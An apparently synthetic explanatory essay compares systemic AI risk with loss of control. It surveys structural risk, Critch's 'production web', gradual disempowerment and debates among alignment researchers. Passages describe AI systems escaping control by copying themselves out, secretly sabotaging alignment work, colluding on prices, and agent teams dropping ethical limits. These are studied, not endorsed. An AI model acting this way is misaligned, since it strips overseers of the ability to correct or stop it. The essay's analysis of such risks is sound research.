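# Systemic risks from AI in markets, war and institutions, compared with loss of control

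## What systemic risk and loss of control mean

Systemic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk of serious harm from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, rather than from one system's fault or one person's malice. For example, trading programs can together drive a market down even though each follows its owner's instructions, and pricing software can keep prices high even though no seller asked for that. Loss of control, the more familiar worry, is the risk that AI systems come to act in ways people can no longer direct, correct or stop. Researchers disagree about how the two risks relate. The answer affects whether effort should go mainly into making each system trustworthy or into changing the conditions under which rivals build and use these systems.

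An AI system's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Alignment is the degree to which the system does what its principal wants.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Much of the vocabulary comes from a short essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). At the time, most writers on AI risk sorted harms into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, such as to fake a politician's speech, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe kept both categories but argued that they direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the tool or the machine that failed. The causes often lie further back, as when a technology changes people's incentives and leads competent, well-meaning decision-makers to take risks they would otherwise have avoided. Zwetsloot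 and Dafoe called this view the structural perspective, and "structural risk" became the usual name for the risks it identifies.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the outbreak of the First World War. European armies mobilised by rail on interlocking schedules, so a government had to decide quickly and could hardly mobilise only part of its army. According to one prominent interpretation, this helped start and widen a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

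The test for a structural risk is whether it would remain if one agent had behaved differently. Taking away a forger's access to the software, or giving the car a more careful engineer, reduces the danger. A structural risk stays roughly the same, because others are under the same pressure and one of them will probably do the same thing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) later extended the test to AI systems. It counts a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

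AI can alter the structure around it. For example, better sensing and data analysis might allow a state to find the missiles and submarines that its rival relies on for retaliation, which would give the rival a reason to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI. Structure can also shape AI. In 2018, an Uber test car killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. The engineers had feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

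*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone helped to write, describes the Uber case as both an accident and a structural failure. It argues that structure is a way of looking at any risk, not a separate category of risks, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much the incentives contributed to a given risk and how far changing them would reduce it. One reader objected that even "accident" was too kind a word for a decision to put appearances ahead of safety. The discussion under the post also mentioned the finer scale that lawyers use, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. If the post is right, as the Uber case suggests, the answers to the one-agent test are a matter of degree, and some cases will fall awkwardly in the middle.

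### A dilemma between two firms

Economists describe this pressure in terms of externalities and social dilemmas. An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose the action. In a social dilemma, each party does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it.

Suppose two firms sell the same AI service, and each employs people who check the system's decisions before they take effect. With checks in place at both, each firm earns 6. A firm that removes its checks gains 4 in saved wages and faster service. More bad decisions then reach customers, and the loss of public trust costs 3 to each firm in the trade, including the one that kept its checks. These are made-up numbers, but they produce the typical pattern:

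| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B removes checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps checks** | A earns 6, B earns 6 | A earns 3, B earns 7 |
| **Firm A removes checks** | A earns 7, B earns 3 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 7 by removing its own and 6 by keeping them. If B removes its checks, A earns 4 by doing likewise and 3 by holding out. Removal pays A one unit more in either case, and B faces the same sums. Both firms end on 4 when 6 was available to both. The externality is the 3 that each firm's decision costs the other. (Customers bear a further cost, which the table omits.)

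For the one-agent test, suppose scrupulous managers take over firm A. A's payoff drops from 4 to 3, B's rises from 4 to 7, and half the damage to the trade remains. Among twenty such firms, one firm's restraint would prevent a twentieth of the damage. A fine of more than 1 for removing checks would reverse every firm's choice. Legislatures and courts can impose such a penalty within a country, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no higher authority can impose one on states.

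The result depends on the numbers. If removing the checks cost a firm more than 4 in its own lost business, it would keep them voluntarily and there would be no dilemma. Whether a real market or arms race has this structure must therefore be established case by case. If firm A could decide only for itself, a loyal adviser, human or machine, would recommend removing the checks. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable adviser could arrange a bargain with firm B instead.

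### Loss of control, narrow and wide

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest thing to an agreed definition of loss of control. More than a hundred experts helped to produce the report, with an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control, which would be extremely costly or impossible. This high bar excludes a chatbot that threatens a user until its developer repairs it.

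Loss of control would require three conditions at once. AI systems would need the relevant capabilities, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. They would need a propensity to use those capabilities to undermine control, either because someone instructed them to or, as more researchers fear, because they are misaligned. And people would have to deploy them with the access and permissions to do damage. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, while others think outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible.

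The two-firm table is also relevant to the condition about deployment. Bengio and colleagues expect economic incentives and strategic pressure to influence where people deploy AI systems, and they warn that deployers may cut back on safeguards that cost time or money. So a social dilemma can contribute to loss of control even on the narrow definition, although that also requires a system inclined to exploit the opportunity.

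Loss of control can also be defined more widely. In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, the subject of their chapter, from passive loss of control, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people over-rely on it for decisions and other important social functions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, likewise include pathways ranging from a system that rapidly copies itself out of its developer's computers to gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Including the passive kind makes a good part of systemic risk a form of loss of control, so people who count only the active kind will tend to see the two as more separate.

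Legislators have also taken up the term "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, list California's Senate Bill 53 and a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among the texts that would have developers assess and reduce the threat.

### How groups of AI systems fail

The players in the two-firm table are firms, but players may increasingly be AI agents, systems that act in pursuit of goals with little supervision. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

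- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal choose incompatible ways of reaching it, as when one driving model pulls right for an ambulance and another pulls left.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals end up with an outcome that some could have improved on at no cost to the rest, as when agents that share a lake fish it until the stock collapses.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing algorithms at neighbouring German petrol stations raise the stations' margins.

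The driving case comes from an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, who trained one language model on the American convention for emergency vehicles and another on the Indian one. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the result shows that good drivers can block each other but is little evidence of how often they would.

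Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse, because these problems come from a tension between the agents' objectives and the outcome people want. Aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge. Some group failures do not obviously depend on the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues attribute the 2010 flash crash, a sudden plunge in American share prices, to network effects and unstable feedback, and do not classify it as miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

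### Why official documents classify the risks differently

Official documents use "systemic risk" in senses that nearly contradict each other. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction, alongside unreliable output. They discuss the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks, and write in their glossary that such risks come from changes in behaviour, organisations and society "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

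European Union law defines systemic risk in nearly the opposite way. The EU's AI Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", with a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale along the value chain. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition. Developers may choose to follow the Code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those who do must always consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the Code describes as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

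The international report includes two warnings that the EU uses "systemic" differently. European lawmakers needed a word for risks that come from the most capable models and are large enough to justify extra duties, and they chose "systemic". The disagreement is over terminology rather than facts, as Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the report, also chaired one of the working groups behind the Code. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a review of 86 academic documents, adopts the EU's broad sense and lists thirteen categories of risk, with "control" alongside discrimination, warfare and the environment.

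Neither scheme has a main heading for interaction between AI systems. Samwald and colleagues mention collusion, mis-coordination and conflict with other AI systems as propensities of a model, which its developer should treat as possible sources of systemic risk. Bengio and colleagues discuss failures among groups of agents under reliability, which is part of their malfunctions category. A price rise or military escalation that results from interaction between several well-behaved systems does not fit well in either place.

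*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) traces the term "systemic risk" to finance, where it means the possible collapse of an entire financial system or market, typically because one institution's failure brings down others connected to it. The mechanism is similar to that in the interaction sense, but this meaning covers only one industry and one kind of outcome. The paper applies the term more broadly, to power grids and welfare systems, and to slow damage such as political polarisation as well as sudden collapse.

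Only the interaction sense of systemic risk is of much use for a comparison with loss of control. The EU defines systemic risk to include loss of control, while the international report puts the two under separate headings, but neither classification shows whether competition between AI users could end with nobody in charge.

### Four views of the relation

On one view, systemic risk is a separate category because interactions between AI systems would still cause harm even if every system served its principal faithfully. A more optimistic view is that well-aligned AI would prevent most such harm by warning principals about it and helping them negotiate a way out. Others see systemic pressure as a slow route to loss of control, in which rivals hand over one decision after another to AI until they can no longer take them back. Sceptics of all three views expect regulators, courts, markets and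 treaties to handle AI's externalities much as they have handled those of earlier technologies.

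## The case for a separate category of risk

In the two-firm example, both firms lost money although each did what made sense for it alone. People who treat systemic risk as a separate category think the same thing could happen across a whole economy, with far worse results. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is an early and detailed statement of this view. The forum post contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI, though no single person, company or machine is the cause. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one.

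### The production web

The main story begins with competing technology companies selling "management assistant" software, which analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it run their staff directly. Firms that hold back lose ground to competitors, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

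At first, boards of directors meet the automated chief executive regularly to correct its course. (Critch added this detail after readers asked why a loyal machine wouldn't just talk to its board.) These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop delegating this way, but they never reach an agreement.

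In Critch's scenario, automated firms close deals faster and negotiate more inventively than firms run by people, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join with new factories whose robots can build almost anything, forming the "production web", a network that can run without input from outside companies. One member develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years machines replace the human workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages. The firms also stop waiting for human-run banks and switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail.

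People benefit from this for a long time. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against the companies, because antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it content. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the facilities are well defended and supply too many basic needs for anyone to shut them down. The companies no longer have a reason to please people, and they gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

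The end of the story is the hardest part to accept, because it is unclear how a firm that served its shareholders would come to have the goal Critch describes, which is, loosely, to maximise production in its industry. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that such firms would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. If each step in a long chain of decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what the principal wanted, about 37 per cent would remain after ten thousand steps and practically nothing after a million. The arithmetic is right, but the argument holds only if nobody corrects the drift. In the story nobody does, because the boards have stopped meeting, so the argument depends on whether competition would force them to stop.

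### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch tells other versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces the engineers first and the managers later. In another, the banks automate and keep pace, and regulators demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract production-web firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose importance.

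Critch calls what the versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its parts. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since different people can lead at different points. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to detach the friend. By analogy, Critch suggests that aligning or shutting down a particular company's AI would not stop a harmful process, and might be harder than changing the conditions that all the companies face.

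This resembles the one-agent test for structural risk, but it adds an explanation of why the harm persists. Critch attributes it to a control loop, a feedback process that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the production web, the loop is competition. A firm that slows down loses business to one that doesn't, so automation continues regardless of which jobs are automated first. Critch cautions against treating such a process as an agent with aims, and adds that some of these processes are good. For example, he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply AI regulation because it might protect society in a similarly self-sustaining way.

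In a second example, two countries each use AI to watch the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. A monitoring system malfunctions and reports an attack. A catastrophic war follows whether the system retaliates automatically or officers act on the false report under standing orders. Better engineering would make the malfunction less likely, but the exchange of threats made it so dangerous.

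One can therefore explain the same disaster by what each agent did or by the pressure on all of them. Critch considers the two explanations compatible, as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. A possible remedy under the first is to give every AI system strong preferences against the marginalisation of people, and under the second it is to reduce competitive pressure and make dealings between firms more cooperative. He thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary, so he argues for a separate category without opposing alignment research.

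A later reviewer admired the post enough to assign it to everyone they mentored, but objected that nearly all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big enough companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes revolt. Critch himself cites work showing that industries have also raced towards higher safety standards. The control loop is probably strong in some industries and weak in others, but we can't tell which from the scenarios.

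### Harm with nobody accountable

Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later included this kind of harm in a general classification of society-wide risks from AI. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts these risks by accountability. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If not, the risk belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". The other five categories all assume identifiable creators and differ in what those creators expected or intended, from a product with unexpectedly large effects to a weapon built by a state. Critch and Russell point out that an earlier taxonomy assumed each system's creators shared one intention. That assumption leaves out harm from many systems whose makers had different purposes.

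One of their invented cases is much smaller than the production web. Scientists release a free program that predicts facts about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to check whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them begin to steal. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate, and because unemployment predicts theft, they arrest more unemployed people. The arrests become data for later predictions. Each employer's forecasts are fairly accurate, partly because other employers act on the same forecasts. If one employer stopped using the program, a few applicants would benefit, but the cycle would continue.

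Critch and Russell also retell the production web with objectives closer to what owners want. The firms now pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their software learned by imitating human business leaders. Critch and Russell compare the outcome to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very difficult to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with their regulators. They conclude that auditing companies one at a time would not be enough, and that some institution would have to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide, since no single company might be responsible for a harmful trend or even able to notice it.

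Critch and Russell give only one real case of interacting algorithms, the flash crash of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage. As they describe it, the crash supports the claim that harm can arise without a responsible party, but not the further claim that people would be unable to recover.

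### Six claims about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a more general argument, based on institutions that already exist. They require neither a sudden advance in AI nor any machine that seeks power. They also apply the word "alignment" to societies, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. The argument has six claims:

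1. Economies, states and other large social systems are fairly well aligned with people, but nothing about them guarantees this.
2. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and also implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
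4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people would lose any real ability to command resources or influence events. In the end they might be unable to keep themselves alive.

### Why societies have served people

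Most of the argument rests on the implicit influence described in the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Farmers, hauliers and baristas provide it mostly out of self-interest, because customers have money, and customers have money mainly because they too do useful work. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of American GDP, and labour's share has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work better than people, workers would have few other tasks to move to. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would lose both their wages and the influence their spending gives them.

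States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in treating this dependence as a main reason why governments became more responsive. Rentier states, which live mostly on revenue from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. AI might free a government from depending on its citizens, both by producing most of the taxable income and by staffing the police and army with machines that never refuse an order.

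Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. This safeguard would weaken if AI systems produced, selected and passed on much of what people read and watch. Kulveit and colleagues see a minor early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and newspapers published its conversations, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' systems.

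In all three areas, the pressure to replace people comes from ordinary incentives. Firms that keep close human oversight risk becoming uncompetitive, and states fear falling behind their rivals. Expectations can speed up the replacement. If workers and employers expect a machine to take over a skill, they have less reason to learn or teach it, so the machine gains an advantage over people sooner.

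### How one failure spreads to the next

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't rely on these institutions to check one another, because the connections between them carry harmful influence as easily as helpful influence. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both law and public attitudes. One institution's attempt to correct another can also turn an economic problem into a political one. If the state taxed AI profits to support everyone, citizens would come to depend on the state just as it stopped depending on their work.

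David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, discussed the argument with 80,000 Hours in January 2026. The interview includes a prediction that many citizens living on a basic income would become something like full-time activists, because lobbying for a larger payment would be their only way to get ahead. It is somewhat reassuring that today's pensioners protect their benefits by voting, without working, but they live in states that still depend on everyone else's work.

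Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay comfortable or grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. The researchers compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms, even in a wealthy economy.

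Relative disempowerment need not make people poorer. If their share of total income fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent while the economy grew a thousandfold, they would have ten times as much income as before. Something else would have to go wrong for them to become poor. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, whose supply is harder to expand, or that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need. Relative disempowerment is therefore easier to defend as a claim than impoverishment. It would also be easy to miss, because GDP and living standards could both be rising.

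### What follows if the argument works

Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did the particular job it was given. Aligning each system with its owner is therefore not enough to keep societies working for people. This doesn't make alignment unnecessary or show that the drift is likely. The outcome resembles loss of control in that people end up unable to direct events, but it belongs in a separate category because its cause is different.

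Much depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system is one that does what its owner asks and approves of, the two-firm table is already enough to show that aligned systems can produce a result that no owner wanted. If an aligned system is one that acts on what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, a world full of such systems could hardly disempower people, and the argument fails by definition. Its proponents need the narrower meaning, which is also the one used here. Even on that meaning, most of the premises are claims about the world that could turn out to be false:

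| Premise | Kind | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal agents can together produce a result that none of their principals wants | Conceptual | Social dilemmas such as the two-firm table |
| Institutions serve people largely because they need human work | Empirical | Labour's share of income, rentier states, the history of taxation and armies |
| AI will replace people in most roles rather than assist them | Empirical (a forecast) | The breadth of tasks AI may come to do, with no earlier technology to compare |
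| Competition punishes those who keep people in charge | Empirical | Reasoning about incentives, and the production web stories |
| Failures spread between institutions faster than institutions correct them | Empirical | Past cases such as tobacco lobbying |
| Permanent loss of influence would be a catastrophe even if people lived in comfort | Conceptual (a value judgement) | The loss of humanity's power to choose its own future |

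The premise about human work is especially hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society without the implicit influence that this work gives people. The evidence has to come from partial cases such as oil states, so confidence in the argument varies. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 estimate by Critch of an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is a personal estimate, not the output of a model. Tom Davidson, a critic, thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining power over the rest.

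Experiments have begun to test whether good behaviour in one AI system carries over to a group. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents set up as a consultancy or a software company. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but followed their ethical specifications less well. Agents working on a narrow piece of a task lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports a similar gap in teams built from Anthropic's Claude models and attributes it partly to diffusion of responsibility among the agents. Naming one agent as safety lead and giving the team a shared safety document brought its behaviour back to the level of a single agent.

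These results weaken the assumption that a system made of safe parts is itself safe, but they don't establish the larger argument. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which argues that aligned agents can form misaligned groups, acknowledges that none of the studies it cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned at the start. The teams in the two experiments were also not rivals with competing owners. A company can appoint a safety lead and fix such a fault in its own team, but no single company in the production web could have resolved the competition among the companies.

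## The case that well-aligned AI would prevent these outcomes

Several alignment researchers think the production web and the six claims about gradual disempowerment leave out what a loyal AI system would do for the people it serves. Such a system could tell them where events were heading and help them change course. These researchers accept that competition between firms and between states is strong, and they mostly expect AI to take over nearly all work. If they are right about loyal systems, ordinary alignment research might be the best protection against systemic risk.

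Different people supplied different parts of this argument, mostly in forum discussions. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An aligned AI system tries to do what its principal wants, which includes warning the principal of serious danger.
2. Human extinction, or the loss of all human influence, would be terrible for the principals themselves, including shareholders, executives and heads of government.
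3. A system capable enough to run a company or a ministry could foresee such an outcome at least as well as a person could.
4. Principals who received a credible warning would change course. If one of them couldn't do so alone, the AI systems would help rivals reach an agreement and keep to it.
5. Aligned AI systems would therefore prevent these outcomes, and if one occurred anyway, some of the systems must have been misaligned.

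The argument doesn't cover harm to people who have no AI system acting for them. It also allows for competition to contribute to a catastrophe. Carl Shulman, who defends the argument, thinks rivalry is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause one.

### Why a loyal firm would fail its owners

Christiano challenged Critch on this in the discussion under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He argued that a firm run by aligned AI would automate fully, join the same trading network and produce about as efficiently as any other. Competition explains why such a firm would produce and reinvest so much, but not what it would do with the proceeds. If food and water ran short, a firm loyal to its shareholders would work as hard to secure them as other firms did to secure electricity. Christiano asked which decision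 a loyal AI chief executive would make differently, and why it wouldn't explain the danger to the board.

Critch answered that the chief executive was being loyal when it stopped meeting the board, because the board had told it to stop. He named antitrust law as one obstacle to an agreement among the boards to slow down.

Christiano agreed that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining, but denied that this chief executive was aligned. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. A system that takes its owner's property, refuses to return it on request and behaves well only under daily inspection falls far short of that definition. Another reader suggested that the two men had different inspections in mind. The system was only slightly misaligned if a small team could fix it in a couple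 of days, but Christiano's description fits better if the repair took much of the effort that went into training it.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about how much a firm gains by ignoring human values. Critch expects organisations that want only more resources to outcompete those that also want other things, while Christiano thinks the advantage is tiny. Suppose most owners reinvest 99 per cent of their income, while one reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold, this owner's share would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, the loss is a little under a third, which helps his case.) Taxes and wars redistribute wealth much faster than this difference in reinvestment does.

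Critch replied that the advantage would come from cooperation. A business culture devoted to efficiency might develop in a country too subtly to alarm its leaders, and a rival country might tolerate a similar culture to keep pace. Because the two cultures would share a simple goal, they might cooperate more easily than the two countries could. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese competitors would lose business to one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but any two firms could do that if both profited. Neither identified a form of cooperation that only firms devoted to efficiency could manage, which leaves a gap in the production web story.

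Another reader doubted that firms serve their shareholders today. A company can raise its share price by polluting a shareholder's town, or by ruining another company the same person has invested in. An AI system built only to raise the share price could do both. This is a more ordinary failure to serve shareholders than the one in Critch's story, though such a system is misaligned by Christiano's definition.

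### Small shortfalls over a million decisions

Critch complained that Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property and so overlooked how small shortfalls compound. For a million decisions, Critch's calculation is

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ e^−100 ≈ 4 × 10^−44,

which is zero for any practical purpose.

The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. If each has a 99.99 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, multiplying a million such chances gives the overall chance of avoiding disaster only under that assumption. But one system and its copies have the same training, so their decisions tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, one system in 10,000 has a fatal flaw and the rest never make a fatal mistake. The chance of avoiding disaster with a given system then stays at 99.99 per cent, however many decisions it makes. Real systems presumably fall between this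 case and full independence.

Alternatively, 0.9999 could be the share of the principal's wishes that survives each decision. Multiplying it across decisions is then valid only if every error pushes the same way and nobody repairs the damage. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, so a million errors of one part in 10,000 would typically shift the result by only about 10 per cent. Even if every error pushed the same way, a board that reviewed its system after every hundred decisions and corrected half of the accumulated shortfall each time would hold the shortfall to about 2 per cent.

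Critch's assumption is reasonable for the world he describes, where competition biases errors towards speed and profit and the boards have stopped their reviews, but it is a poor one for imperfect systems in general.

Critch considered whether systems close enough to perfect alignment would keep improving until they reached it, and doubted that they would. Tom Davidson takes the idea more seriously in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). If disempowerment took years, people could meanwhile set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person. Systems aligned well enough to make progress would help build better-aligned successors, while systems that secretly sabotaged the work would pose the familiar danger of AI that seeks power. A middling level of alignment might therefore not last long, though Davidson admits that it could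 persist if alignment became harder as AI took on more complicated work.

### Whether loyal systems could supply the cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, accepted that AI systems serving different people might compete in ways that hurt them all, but argued that people with aligned systems could ask those systems to design more cooperative ones. Kosoy added that an uncooperative system would have a reason to become more cooperative even if it saw only a small chance that its rivals would do the same.

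In the two-firm example, firm A's system could adopt this rule: keep human checks if firm B's system demonstrably follows the same rule, and remove them otherwise. If B's system adopts the rule too, both firms earn 6 instead of 4; otherwise, A still earns 4. A loses nothing by adopting the rule, so even a slight chance that B's system does the same makes it worthwhile.

It is hard to show that B's system will sincerely follow the rule. If it only pretends to, A keeps its checks and earns 3. With these payoffs, A should take the risk only if B is more than one-third likely to be sincere. Arguing against his own position, Davidson described how countries might get stuck here. One country's AI would have to inspect the code and training data of the other's AI to be sure of its intentions. The other country would refuse because it couldn't be sure that the inspecting AI would keep its secrets,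 so each AI would need to pass an inspection before anyone let it carry one out.

Rivals must also agree on how to divide the gains. David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replied to Davidson that there is usually no clearly correct way to do this. The two firms could earn 12 together by keeping their checks, and one could pay the other to split that sum in many ways. If each holds out for 7, they reach no agreement and continue to earn 4 each. A loyal adviser might recommend holding out if it judged that the other firm would probably give way.

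*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates problems of control from problems of cooperation in a mathematical model where several principals each delegate to an agent. Control problems arise when an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, and cooperation problems arise when the agents work badly together. Either kind can come from conflicting preferences or from incompetence. In the model, solving the control problem alone doesn't guarantee the principals a good result. This is compatible with Kosoy's claim that aligned systems could develop cooperation, even if they lack it at first. Experiments with obedient agents sharing a resource can test, on a small scale, whether they would develop it in time.

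### Warnings, and whether anyone would act on them

In an exchange with Kulveit and Krueger, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. If the answer is a warning that every human would lose power, he expects them to choose another arrangement. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their positions, and Greenblatt thinks this selfish motive would be enough to leave some people in charge, even if rivals never reached an agreement.

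Krueger thinks that leaders who stop to take advice would lose to those who don't. When machines can simulate a meeting in seconds, a company that gives its managers hours or weeks to think might not survive. In his simple model, team A asks its AI for as much power as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, but on the condition that its people are sure to stay in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Krueger predicts that team A will survive, but that its people will no longer be in control.

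Greenblatt replied that B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way and defer to its people only about how to use it. Feeding everyone costs about 1 per cent of world output today and would cost proportionately less in a far richer economy. So B would give up almost nothing and would win nearly half the time. (Another reader objected that living as comfortably as people do now costs much more than food.)

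Greenblatt's estimate is lower if nobody has solved alignment. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and then spends a month on alignment research that has a 50% chance of working. B finishes first in a third of cases and has an aligned system in half of those, so it succeeds one time in six. Greenblatt attributes the difference to misalignment and treats the month as a one-time delay. But Krueger expects trade-offs between safety and performance to persist, partly because establishing that a system deserves trust is expensive.

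In Krueger's most useful example, a loyal and honest AI adviser tells its principal that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. Krueger thinks people would accept. If they accepted ten such offers, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35 per cent. This figure assumes that the risks are independent, which is easier to defend here than in Critch's calculation, at least if each successor uses new and untested methods. It is therefore less certain that warnings would change behaviour than that aligned systems would give them.

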